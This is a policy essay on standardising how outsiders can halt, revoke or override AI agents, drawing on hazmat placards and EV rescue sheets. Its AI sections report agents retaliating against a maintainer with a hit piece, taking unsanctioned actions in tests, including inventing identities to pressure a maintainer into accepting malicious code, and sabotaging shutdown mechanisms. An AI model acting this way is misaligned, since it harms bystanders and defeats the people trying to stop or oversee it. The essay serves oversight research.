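# Standardizing how outsiders halt or override AI agents from different vendors

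## What it takes for an outsider to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it act through tools, accounts and other services with little supervision. Its vendor is the company that makes and supplies the agent or the model inside it. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs it for their own purposes. An outsider is anyone else who is harmed by the agent's actions or has to respond to them, such as a firefighter, a website operator or a public authority. Outsiders are often the first to notice that an agent is doing harm. Several American proposals of 2026 would require "AI kill switches", and some would let officials order their use. What an outsider can do about someone else's agent is a separate question, which railways, factories and fire services faced in other forms long before AI.

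In a hypothetical case, company A sells access to an AI model. B, a small travel agency, uses the model in an agent that arranges group tours. The agent runs on servers that B rents from C, a cloud company, and has B's login to D, a restaurant reservation website. One weekend, the agent tries to hold places for tours that nobody has paid for yet, and books every table at E's restaurant for the next three weeks under made-up names. E's reservation book is full, but no guests arrive. E's screen doesn't show that a machine made the bookings, whose machine it was, or where it runs. E can telephone D, but D may not answer on a Sunday.

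In a real case from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting library for the Python programming language, turned down code from an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The agent behind the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. Shambaugh's own post about the incident, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent as "of unknown ownership". Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought it was running on OpenClaw, a program for operating agents, partly because the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji. The operator later came forward, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026).

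In a second case, a government body took B's place. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. Refusing protects the project but does not stop the agent, and in Shambaugh's case the refusal set off the blog post.

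### The model and the program

Where an outsider could stop an AI agent depends on how the agent's parts work together. A language model by itself only produces output, so it cannot book a table. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for software developers, the company's model Claude "never runs anything on its own". The deployer's program sends the model a task and a list of operations the program can perform. The model replies with a structured request that names one of the operations and fills in the details. The program carries out the request and sends back the result, and the process repeats until the model replies without a request.

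Google's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour for its Gemini models. In its example, a user asks for romantic lighting, and the model returns the name of a function for setting the lights, with a brightness of 25 and a colour temperature of "warm". The lights change only when the application runs the function.

In E's case, the model only produced short messages amounting to "reserve, E's restaurant, Friday, eight o'clock, six people". B's program, which holds the login, sent each booking to D. The legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so someone with the right access can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

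How reassuring this is depends on what B allows the program to do. If the program can also rent servers and open accounts, it will carry out the model's requests to do those things just as it carries out a booking, and experimenters have already seen models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The vendor also sometimes runs part of the program as well as the model. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the loop can go through several rounds there before the deployer's program receives anything. For those tools, A could stop the actions as well as the requests. But by Anthropic's account, the vast majority of tool use calls code that the deployer runs. So B usually runs the half of the agent that acts, and E has no way of identifying B.

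### Where a stop can take hold

AI has several small kill switches controlled by different parties. In a factory, "it's one big switch", Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the places where AI can be stopped intervention levels. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control over the stop there, who need not be the AI's developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything in the building.

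Applied to E's restaurant, with Perez's account of who usually controls what, the levels look like this:

| Level | Who controls it | Surgical stop | Blunt stop | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Chip maker or regulator; data centre or utility | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Anything running in another building |
| Network | C or another network operator | Block one address | Cut connections among many addresses | The program, which may reconnect from elsewhere |
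| Model access | A | End B's access to the model | Stop the model answering anybody | The program, with requests it has already received |
| Agent program | B, or C as operator of the server | End this one process | Shut down the server | The model; B can also restart the program elsewhere |
| Credentials and tools | B, and D for accounts on its own site | Withdraw the agent's login at D | Close every account B has | The agent, which may try another route |

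None of the halts listed in the rows gets E the tables back. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping, because a halt at any level does not undo the messages an agent has sent, the orders it has placed or the records it has changed.

For someone standing beside the machine, cutting the power is probably the most dependable way to stop an agent. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, told Hall about local shutdowns, though he thought a global one almost impossible. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American authorities could not lawfully cut the electricity fast enough even for a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their connection to the grid. The two views are compatible,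 because pulling the cable is easy for the data centre's own staff but very hard for anyone who must first find the building and then compel the staff to act.

Nitzberg suggested to Hall that the control be moved into the chips themselves. Every chip in a data centre would need a message from the authorities each minute to keep working. Unlike most proposals, this would work on any vendor's model. But the authorities would hold the switch, so E would still have to persuade them to use it for something as minor as a restaurant's reservations.

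Cutting off access to a model can affect more people than intended. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The same thing would happen lower down the scale. To withdraw a single login, D has to know which login is at fault, and E can't tell because of the made-up names. D could instead close all online booking for E's restaurant, but that would block genuine guests as well as the agent. Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a stop may need to establish: where the incident originates, which intervention is the least disruptive one that will work, who owns it and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. E can help verify the result by watching the reservation book, but depends on others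 for the rest. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues for such switches and estimates that a developer might need hours, days or longer to get another company's system shut down. That is an advocate's estimate, but a restaurant owner is unlikely to be quicker.

### Who may stop what

Knowing the levels does not settle who ought to be able to use them. Perez argues that a stop is an institution as much as a device, and breaks it into four questions:

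- What can be stopped, at which point, how fast, and with what collateral harm?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify the stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding that the evidence is there?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize current proposals for leaving unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified.

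Perez applies the questions to four kinds of stop. An escalator is the easy case because the hazard is in plain view, anybody may press the red button, and pressing it takes no expertise. In a process plant, such as a refinery, an abrupt halt can itself cause an explosion or a toxic release, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. The worker who sees the danger there may not be entitled to act. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the power to order one. On a railway, a passenger may raise the alarm, but the driver and the controllers must make the stop safe for other trains on the line.

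With an AI agent, all these difficulties can arise at once, and the agent may also work around attempts to stop it. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of it, but nobody can stop all of it, and knowledge of the harm is spread among people who may have no dealings with one another. Perez gives the example of a kitchen fire in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child is in the same position as E, except that the child can see the oven.

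Perez offers some evidence on which of the four questions goes unanswered in practice. In that study, two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Perez then looked at cases where a stop had been possible but never came. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical means of intervening but no clear authority to use it. With physical harms and agentic systems, the technical capacity was mostly missing. The language models were judging what might have happened from written reports, so the split is a rough guide at best. If it holds, a common stop button would help most with agents and rather little with deepfakes, where people mainly lack clear authority to intervene.

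### Describing a control and fixing one

"Stopping" an AI agent can mean halting it, revoking its access or overriding it, and each would have a different result for E. Halting an agent means ending or suspending what it is doing. B could halt the booking agent by closing the program, but the false reservations would stay in the book. Revoking an agent's access means withdrawing the keys, passwords or permissions it needs in order to act. D can do this without B's help, but B's program keeps running and may turn to another booking site. Overriding an agent means taking it over or redirecting it, for instance by having it cancel every reservation it made at E's restaurant. E would presumably like this best, but it requires the most access and would be the most dangerous power to give to a stranger.

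Even a plain halt can do damage. If the same agent is rebooking a tour group whose hotel has just closed, stopping it on Saturday night leaves thirty people with nowhere to stay. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm, including harm from the stop itself. E cannot tell whether B's agent is in a safe state.

Two kinds of standard could help E. A description standard specifies how makers describe a hazard or a control, but lets the machines themselves differ. For agents, it might require every booking at D to carry a label in a common format, with the deployer's name, a staffed telephone number, and instructions for stopping that particular agent. A control standard specifies the control itself, so that the same action works on every maker's machine. For agents, this would be one command that E could send through D to suspend any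 vendor's agent.

The label is cheaper for vendors, but it works only if the outsider has time to read it and the deployer answers the phone. The command would work faster and without B's cooperation. However, a rival restaurant could use it to sabotage B's tours unless the agent could check that the command came from someone entitled to give it (authentication). Agents have already failed at this. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

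Other industries have had to choose between the label and the command, or have ended up with some of each, for tank lorries, electric cars, factory machines, lifts, trains and driverless taxis. We can use their experience to test whether a stranger at the scene needs the same control on every maker's machine or can manage with a reliable description of controls that differ. We can also see who needed the power to make every maker comply.

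## Hazard placards on dangerous goods

A firefighter who reaches an overturned tanker is in much the same position as E with the travel agency's bookings. Strangers own the tanker and loaded it, and the driver may be dead or gone. But the firefighter can at least read the hazard placards, a description standard for cargo that any trained crew can understand.

### How separate schemes became one list

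Until the 1950s, railways, shipping authorities and national governments each classified and labelled dangerous cargo differently, so a drum of solvent might need one label on a train and another on a ship. The push for a common scheme seems to have come more from trade than from any one accident. A committee of experts drafted the first version, which the United Nations published in October 1956 as *Transport of Dangerous Goods*. It divided dangerous goods into classes, listed the principal goods in each, and recommended labels and shipping papers.

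The older schemes remained in use for a time. Europe's railways had their own rules, known by the French initials RID, which differed from American practice. According to a later United Nations report, experts from the RID countries agreed to propose that Europe label gas cylinders the way the United States already did.

Each substance or group of similar substances on the UN list has a four-digit UN number. Petrol is 1203 and chlorine is 1017, in every language and under every brand name. The list needs constant updating as new chemicals come on the market. Another United Nations report included a form for proposing additions. The United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* have reached their twenty-fourth revised edition.

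The recommendations are not binding. According to the Logistics Cluster, a group of aid organisations that coordinates humanitarian freight, countries may adopt them, add to them or leave parts out. Governments had to make them compulsory, and European countries did so for road transport through ADR, a 1957 treaty. Under ADR, a tanker carries an orange plate that shows a number for the kind of danger above the UN number.

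In the United States, several federal agencies regulated different materials and modes of transport until Congress moved most of that work to the new Department of Transportation in 1966. The history is in the National Academies' *Hazardous Materials Shipment Information For Emergency Response* (1993), a study that Congress commissioned. A 1975 act let the department set rules for every mode and override inconsistent state and local rules, so no state can invent its own placard symbols. In 1990 Congress extended the federal rules to lorries that never leave their home state.

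Accidents added to the pressure for better rules. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Transportation of Hazardous Materials*, a 1986 study for Congress, named two that had raised concern. In 1982 a petrol tanker burned in the Caldecott Tunnel near Oakland, California, and in 1984 gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.

American lorries and railcars carry diamond-shaped placards on the front, back and both sides. The colour, the symbol and a number in the bottom corner show the class of hazard. A skull and crossbones, for example, means poison. Tankers and other bulk loads must also display the UN number.

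Buildings in the United States often have a different diamond, defined in NFPA 704, a standard published by the National Fire Protection Association, which is a private body. Its blue, red and yellow squares show ratings from 0 to 4 for health danger, fire risk and chemical instability. The white square is for special warnings, such as a reaction with water. The diamond doesn't name the substance.

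A load can end up covered by neither the transport rules nor the storage rules. In 1988, six American firefighters died when explosives blew up in two burning trailers at a construction site. The trailers had no transport placards, and the standards of the time called for removing placards from explosives vehicles after the journey. According to the National Academies, the crew heard on the way that there might be explosives, but the fire department had no record of their type, quantity or location.

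### From the plate to the hose

Suppose a crew finds an overturned tanker with 33 over 1203 on its orange plate. In the upper number, a 3 means a flammable liquid, and doubling the digit means the danger is greater. So 33 means a highly flammable liquid, which can give off enough vapour to ignite below 23°C. Diesel, which is harder to light, has 30. An X in front of the upper number would mean that the cargo reacts dangerously with water. The lower number, 1203, identifies the cargo as petrol.

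A North American crew would look up 1203 in the Emergency Response Guidebook, which the transport departments of the United States, Canada and Mexico publish together and give to fire and police services free of charge. The number leads to guide 128, a two-page sheet for flammable liquids that do not mix with water. The current edition dates from 2024, but the main instructions were already in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *2004 Emergency Response Guidebook* (2004):

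- Keep people at least 50 metres from the spill in every direction. Stay upwind and off low ground, where the vapour collects.
- Remove anything that could ignite the vapour.
- After a large spill, consider evacuating people for at least 300 metres downwind.
- If the tank is on fire, clear 800 metres in every direction. Fight a large fire with foam, fog or water spray, not a straight jet of water.
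- Withdraw at once if the safety vents get louder or the tank changes colour.

The guidebook is for the first phase of an incident. After that, the crew needs the shipping papers, which must give the cargo's exact name and quantity and a 24-hour telephone number. American crews can also call CHEMTREC, the chemical industry's hotline, whose staff look up the product and can connect them to the shipper.

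These steps follow the order in which crews need the information. Firefighters and industry specialists told the National Academies in interviews that crews first need to know that a hazardous material is present, then its general type, and only then its technical name, quantity and packaging. A diamond that crews can recognize from a distance meets the first need, even if they can't read the number on it.

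One guide page can cover every petrol tanker because petrol burns the same way regardless of who refined it or who built the tanker. AI agents are less uniform. Two agents built on the same model can have quite different passwords and tools, and a deployer can change these overnight. A number on E's bookings would therefore have to stand for what the agent can do rather than its vendor. The code 33 over 1203 also doesn't help anyone find the shut-off valve on a particular tanker. For that, a crew needs a description of the tanker itself, like the rescue sheets made for cars.

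### Who attaches the signs, and how often they are wrong

In the United States, the shipper must supply the placards for a lorry, and the carrier may not move it without them. Federal inspectors visit shippers and carriers, while state inspectors, who are partly federally funded, stop lorries at the roadside. ADR has no inspectors or penalties of its own, so each member country checks vehicles and punishes offenders under its own law.

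The American act of 1990 increased the maximum civil penalty from $10,000 to $25,000 and set criminal penalties of up to $500,000, five years in prison or both. Later laws and adjustments for inflation have raised the civil maximum to roughly $100,000 per violation. German law allows fines of up to €50,000.

Even with inspections and fines, many placards were wrong. State police found placard violations on about 30% of the hazardous-materials lorries they inspected and faults in the shipping papers on about 25%, according to the National Academies. About a third of the lorries ticketed over placards had faults so serious that inspectors took them off the road. On the railways in Illinois, placards or papers were missing or incorrect for only 2 to 3% of shipments. Part of the gap is probably because a few large railways carry most rail freight, while lorries with dangerous goods belong to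 firms ranging from oil companies to local heating-fuel suppliers. These figures are more than thirty years old, and if inspectors picked out lorries that looked suspicious, the rate among all hazardous-materials lorries was lower.

Some wrong placards do no harm. The National Academies reviewed 125 incidents, 80 with lorries and 45 with trains, to find out how often poor information hampers a crew. All the incidents had involved deaths, injuries, evacuations or major closures. Crews had trouble getting the information they needed in 24 of them, about a quarter of the lorry cases and a tenth of the rail cases. The committee called its conclusions tentative because it had reconstructed most of the cases from other investigators' files. Several cases had more than one problem, so the counts below add up to more than 24.

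| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or papers missing or incorrect | 10 | A lorry with industrial batteries had no placard, and firefighters worked for over an hour before they learned of the corrosive cargo |
| Sign or papers destroyed or out of reach | 2 | The placards burned and the driver died, so the crew closed the highway and let the lorry burn |
| Sign and papers correct but unhelpful | 8 | A mixed load carried a placard with only the word "Dangerous" |
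| Cargo exempt from the rules | 8 | A burning trailer had no placard because it was in use for storage |
| Driver or train crew no help | 6 | A train crew left the scene with the shipping papers |
| Responders did not use what they had | 4 | The shipper's emergency number was on the papers, but seven hours passed before anyone rang it |

Stricter inspection would help with the first of these problems, but not with the unhelpful signs or the exempt cargoes, where the crew didn't know what it was facing even though shippers and carriers had followed the rules. The unhelpful sign was often the "Dangerous" placard, which the rules allowed on a mixed load as long as no single shipment weighed more than 5,000 pounds. The limit is now 2,205 pounds. The Research and Special Programs Administration's *Improvements to Hazardous Materials Identification Systems* (1994), a proposal for new federal rules,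 drew on the study's recommendations.

Errors also make responders doubt correct information. Many responders told the National Academies that they did not fully trust the system, and crews tended to close roads and evacuate workplaces as a precaution even when the information they had was right. A missing placard is hard to interpret too. A New York City firefighter estimated that about one in ten callouts of the city's hazardous-materials unit turned out to involve harmless cargo. When a tank lorry without placards rolled into a river, responders needed several hours to confirm that nothing in it was dangerous. E would have this trouble with any unlabelled booking, which could come from a guest or from an agent whose deployer had left the label off. Careless deployers are presumably the most likely to omit it.

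Congress had commissioned the study to find out whether a national computer system would work better. Shippers and carriers would have recorded every hazardous shipment as it moved, and a firefighter could have looked up a lorry by its number plate. The committee advised against it. Clerical errors in the data would carry over into the computer, many small firms had no means of tracking their shipments, and even a much more modest version would have cost about $300 million to start. The committee also expected only limited gains from better information, perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. Most of the injuries it studied came from the crash itself or from an explosion or fire before any crew could have arrived.

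### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing failed. Of the 38 derailed cars, 11 held hazardous materials. A fire spread through the wreck and burned away the placards, so responders couldn't immediately identify the hazards, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*.

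The crews' other source was the train consist, which lists the cars in order and the cargo of each. It was intact but reached them late. The NTSB's *Recommendation Report* (2025) names this delay as a safety issue, along with the illegible placards and the inadequate training of volunteer firefighters.

Destroyed or unreachable signs were the rarest problem in the 1993 study, with two cases in 125, because few incidents involve a serious fire. But crews most need to know what is in the tanks during the kind of fire that can burn off a placard, so a count of cases understates this weakness. The national computer system had been meant mainly for this situation, but the committee instead suggested a trial on the railways, which already tracked their cars by computer. Morris's summary of the study, *Hazardous Materials Shipment Information for Emergency Response*, put the cost of the trial at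 $4 million to $7 million. In June 2024, federal regulators ordered railways to keep electronic cargo lists up to date and to send them to local responders promptly after an accident.

The hardest decision in East Palestine depended on the condition of the chemical in the tank cars, which even a fireproof placard could not have shown. Three days after the derailment, the incident commander agreed to let the railway's contractors release and burn the vinyl chloride in five cars, because the contractors feared that a chemical reaction would make the cars explode. Everyone knew by then what the cars contained, but the commander depended on the railway and its contractors to learn what state it was in. Specialists from the manufacturer, Oxy Vinyls, did not believe that the reaction was under way, but the commander never heard this. The NTSB later found that the burn had been unnecessary, and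 criticised the lack of accurate, timely and comprehensive information for local commanders.

### The proposal to take the signs down

Anyone can read a placard, including someone looking for a target. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government considered removing placards from railcars. Christopher Drew described a plan to remove them from all tank cars in the New York Times in March 2005. The Center for Effective Government's *Homeland Security Won't Remove Hazmat Signs* (2005) describes a narrower plan, limited to cargoes that are poisonous to inhale.

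The fear behind the plan had some basis. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the FBI warned in October 2002 that al Qaeda might target containers of hazardous material, and intelligence services had captured al Qaeda photographs of American railway engines, cars and crossings. An attack on a tank car of chlorine in the middle of a city could kill many people, and an attacker could identify the car by its placard.

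Firefighters and rail workers objected strongly to removing the placards. Drew reported that crews approaching a wreck read them through binoculars to learn what may be leaking before they get close. The Department of Transportation also opposed removal. Leiser and Schneider of the St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported that the department's own study had concluded that removal would endanger the people who respond to wrecks and leaks, while the Department of Homeland Security was doubtful about keeping the placards.

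In January 2005, while the question was still open, a train derailed in Graniteville, South Carolina, and released chlorine that killed nine people and injured 554. The accident was evidence for both sides, because it showed what an attacker could do with one railcar and also that crews have to deal with such releases when there is no attacker. The Sun Journal reported that lawmakers who wanted to keep the placards cited the accident, along with an acid leak in Utah that had forced 6,000 people to evacuate.

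Michael Chertoff (2005), then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced at a fire services dinner that April that the government would keep the placards. The Department of Homeland Security had reviewed other technologies and consulted responders and rail operators, and it called the decision a "common sense approach to risk management".

The decision to keep the placards looks right. An attacker has weeks to learn which trains carry chlorine and can often recognise a tank car by its shape, whereas a crew at a wreck has minutes. Removing the placards would have made every crew's job harder and might barely have slowed a patient attacker. The same reasoning would support a public label on an AI agent's bookings. It does not extend to a shared stop command, because anyone who stole the command, like anyone who stole a firefighter's lift key, would gain control and not just information.

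## Rescue sheets for electric vehicles

Firefighters who free people from a crashed car need to know where they can safely cut. An electric car has a battery of several hundred volts, usually under the floor, with cables running from it to the motor and the charging socket. According to *ISO 17840*, a guide by CTIF, the international association of fire services, the battery and wiring can electrocute rescuers or passengers if someone cuts them in the wrong place or tows the car before disarming it. The layout depends on the make and model (U.S. Fire Administration, 2022), so a cut that is safe on one car may go through a live cable on another.

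A vehicle model's rescue sheet is a document of a few pages, written by the manufacturer, that shows rescue crews where the dangerous parts are and how to make them safe. An international standard, ISO 17840, sets the layout, symbols and colours, so a crew that has learned to read one manufacturer's sheets can read any other's. This is a description standard, because only the sheets, not the vehicles, have to look alike.

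### Using a sheet at a crash

ISO 17840 has four parts:

- Part 1 sets out the rescue sheet for cars and light commercial vehicles.
- Part 2 does the same for buses, coaches and heavy lorries.
- Part 3 is a template for the emergency response guide, a longer document with the same headings as the sheet. Fire services use it mainly for training and for planning how to respond.
- Part 4 defines symbols for the energy that drives the vehicle. A symbol can show two sources for a hybrid, and whether a gas is lighter or heavier than air, so a crew knows whether a leak will rise or collect along the ground.

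*Rescue Sheet Guidelines* (Adalian, Vollmacher et al., 2020) explains how to fill in a rescue sheet, with extracts from Lynk & Co, Tesla, Toyota and Škoda sheets. Suppose a crew with such a sheet reaches an electric car that has hit a wall, with the driver trapped inside.

The crew first checks that it has the right sheet by comparing the wreck with the two pictures at the top of the front page, which also gives the make, model, body type and years of production. Below the pictures, drawings of the car from above and from the side show where the important components are, in standard colours. Orange marks high voltage, yellow marks low voltage, blue marks airbags, and sea green marks high-strength parts of the body, which are hard to cut. The drawing can also give the battery's chemistry and voltage, for instance lithium-ion and 400 volts.

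The other pages have up to ten numbered chapters, roughly in the order a crew works. For an electric car, chapter 1 starts with a warning in capitals that a silent car may still be on and could move without a sound. Chapter 2 covers blocking the wheels, setting the parking brake and putting the car in "P". It also shows where the crew may and may not lift the car, since a jack in the wrong place could press into the battery.

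Chapter 3 explains how to switch off the high voltage. In many electric cars, relays connect the main battery to the rest of the car only while a low-voltage circuit holds them closed. A firefighter without protective equipment can isolate the battery in these cars by cutting a marked loop of low-voltage cable. Other cars have a disconnect in the high-voltage circuit, and anyone who touches it needs protection such as insulating gloves. The sheet has a different symbol for each kind of disconnect, because confusing them could be fatal. It gives a main method and, if there is one, an alternative in case the crash has crushed the part of the car that contains the main disconnect.

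Chapter 4 helps the crew reach the driver. It shows which windows are tempered glass and will shatter when struck, and which are laminated, so the crew has to saw through them. It can also explain how unusual seats, steering columns and door latches work. If the battery catches fire, the crew turns to chapter 6, which should show how to get water into the battery and warn if it may reignite. The other chapters cover stored energy, submersion, towing, extra information and the meaning of the symbols.

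The chapter numbers are the same on every sheet. If a maker has nothing to add about submersion, it leaves out chapter 7, but towing is still chapter 8. In a fire, a firefighter can go straight to chapter 6 for any make of car. Adalian and colleagues also tell makers to use as little text as possible, partly so that a crew can follow a sheet written in another language.

### From the sun visor to the safety rating

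Rescue sheets are older than the standard. The German motoring club ADAC campaigned from about 2009 for drivers to keep a printed sheet behind the sun visor, where rescue crews could find it. In 2012, France and Germany proposed a common layout. The ISO project formally began in 2014, with CTIF and car makers taking part. The part on cars came out in 2015, and the whole set was complete by 2019. Kurt Vollmacher, a Belgian firefighter who also co-wrote the guidelines, led the project for much of that time.

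Firefighters' habits influenced even small details. The 2015 edition reserved a red outline for parts that go off in a crash, such as airbag inflators. But crews were also used to seeing red around gas struts, the sealed cylinders that hold up a tailgate and can be dangerous in a fire, so the ISO group changed the definition to let gas struts stay red. A revised edition of the standard's part on cars followed in 2022.

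ISO cannot make anyone follow its standards. CTIF's *ISO 17840* (2020) described this standard as voluntary and said it was up to manufacturers, governments and transport companies to put it into practice. In Finland, the fire services set an example by first putting the energy symbols on their own vehicles, and bus companies followed.

Car makers had a stronger reason to comply once safety ratings covered rescue sheets. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. It can't ban a car, but buyers see the stars and makers advertise them. Its 2020 rescue requirements called for sheets that follow ISO 17840, including the full and exact legend of symbols.

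The ratings also affect what firefighters find in a car. Adalian and colleagues expected Euro NCAP's incentives to make a new airbag more common. It inflates between the front seats, and few crews had seen one in a wreck. They recommended that makers highlight it on the front page. Euro NCAP was thus encouraging makers to add an unfamiliar part and to tell rescuers about it.

In June 2020, Euro NCAP released Euro Rescue, a free phone app developed with CTIF. It has the rescue sheets for most cars sold in Europe. Rescuers can still use the app if a fire has destroyed the paper sheet behind the car's sun visor.

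To use the app, the crew still has to know which model of car it is dealing with. ISO 17840 doesn't cover how to identify the model, whether from the number plate, the chassis number or an automatic emergency call. Identifying it can be hard when the car is badly burnt or crushed. The stickers with energy symbols, which CTIF promotes mainly for buses and other heavy vehicles, show the fuel but not the model. CTIF and Euro NCAP hope that cars will eventually send their rescue information to crews' phones by radio. E has the same problem identifying the booking agent.

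The standard also leaves out the rescue procedure and training. A sheet shows where the cable loop is, but the crew has to decide whether to cut it before or after stabilising the car, and who does what in the meantime. Each fire service has to work this out for itself, using the longer guides.

### What the guides left out

A guide can have the right headings and still lack the information a crew needs. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied four Tesla fires from 2017 and 2018. Three followed high-speed crashes, and in all three the battery reignited after firefighters had put the fire out. *Risks to Emergency Responders from High-Voltage, Lithium-Ion Battery Fires* (2021), the NTSB's summary of its 2020 study, traces the danger to "stranded" energy, which remains in a damaged battery. Cutting the loop of cable separates the battery from the rest of the car but does not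 discharge it, so the car may still be unsafe.

The NTSB also compared 36 emergency response guides. All explained how to reduce the risk of electric shock, including how to disconnect the battery. None dealt with stranded energy, for instance by giving steps to prevent reignition, according to Click2Houston's *NTSB says vehicle battery fires pose risks to 1st responders* (2021). InsideEVs reported that only two guides, for a Mitsubishi plug-in hybrid and a Proterra electric bus, had specific instructions for a fire in the battery pack.

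These omissions were serious because a damaged battery can catch fire again later, perhaps in a tow yard, even after it has been disconnected, the cables are dead and the shock hazard is over. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not require them, asked manufacturers to model their guides on ISO 17840 and to add details for each vehicle on fighting battery fires, preventing reignition and storing the wreck.

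The NTSB also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, to copy Europe and count the guides in its safety ratings. NHTSA (2021) replied that working directly with the emergency services would be more effective. It pointed out that the National Fire Protection Association, the private body responsible for the diamond on buildings, already made manufacturers' guides available online.

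### The American rule

NHTSA later chose a stronger measure than the one it had turned down. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles* (2024), a final rule from December 2024, sets new requirements for electrical and battery safety. It also created a separate regulation, part 561, which requires manufacturers to supply a rescue sheet and an emergency response guide for every electric, hybrid or fuel-cell model the standard covers. Manufacturers must submit both to NHTSA in the ISO 17840 format before they sell or lease the first vehicle of that model. The NTSB told NHTSA that this was better than the NTSB's own idea of using the ratings.

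The requirements have different compliance dates:

| Requirement | Compliance date |
|---|---|
| Rescue sheets and emergency response guides | 22 December 2025 |
| Electrical and battery safety, vehicles up to 4,536 kg | 1 September 2027 |
| Electrical and battery safety, heavier vehicles | 1 September 2028 |

Small-volume manufacturers, and companies that finish or alter other makers' vehicles, get an extra year. The government delayed the rule's effective date by about a month, to 20 March 2025, but kept the same deadline for the documents, according to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. Anyone can now look up the documents by make and model in NHTSA's *Emergency Response Guides* database.

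Car makers put up little resistance. Tesla, Volkswagen and Lucid were among those that supported the requirement to submit documents, and NHTSA expected no notable costs because makers were already sending guides to the fire association voluntarily. They mainly had to adopt the common format and send the files to a new address. Volkswagen did object to the original deadline because it would have made drawings of a new model public before its launch. NHTSA moved the deadline to the first sale, when crews might start to encounter the car.

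The manufacturers also won a concession on enforcement. A manufacturer normally has to recall a vehicle that breaches a federal safety standard. Most manufacturers that commented on the point wanted the documents kept out of the standard so that an error in a guide would not lead to a recall. NHTSA agreed and put the requirement in part 561 instead. A manufacturer that fails to submit a sheet can face civil penalties or a court order, but does not have to recall the cars.

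NHTSA does not edit the sheets, and makers are responsible for correcting their own mistakes. A firefighter at a crash may therefore be the first to discover that a cable is not where the drawing shows it. A similar rule for AI agents would also have to deal with such errors, probably more often, because deployers can change an agent's tools quickly.

In addition to documents, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted permanent, standardised labels on the cars to show shock hazards and the points where a crew can isolate the battery. NHTSA replied that labels were outside the scope of the rule. It kept an older requirement for orange covering on high-voltage cables, which crews can recognise on any make of car without looking anything up.

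### Doors that nobody could open

China has decided that describing a car's doors in a rescue sheet isn't enough. Many newer cars, especially electric ones, have flush outside handles and electronic buttons in place of a mechanical latch. Tesla popularized the design, which looks sleek and reduces drag, but the buttons may not work if a crash cuts the power.

People inside the car then need a manual release, which differs by maker. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted in Eckert and Colias's *What we know about the door handles*, says that on some cars people can pull the ordinary inside lever twice, while on Teslas the release is in the door pocket or under a panel and isn't clearly marked.

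A 2022 Tesla Model 3 caught fire after a head-on collision, and its electronic controls failed. The owner couldn't find the manual release but escaped by climbing into the back and out through a rear window. Kovac (2026), in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*, describes the case and cites a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation that identified at least 15 people who died in crashes where Tesla doors could not open. The figure doesn't show how many would have survived if the doors had worked, since some may have died of their crash injuries.

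A release inside the car is also little help to a rescuer if the occupants are unconscious. In October 2025, Chinese state media reported that the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had died after a crash and fire because passers-by could not open the doors (Li and Park, *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China*).

China approved a mandatory standard for door handles, GB 48001-2026, on 28 January 2026. Every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release on both the outside and the inside, according to Li (2026) in *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the rule applies to new models from 1 January 2027 and to already approved models from 1 January 2029. Michigan Public (2026) called China the first country to require doors that open mechanically from either side.

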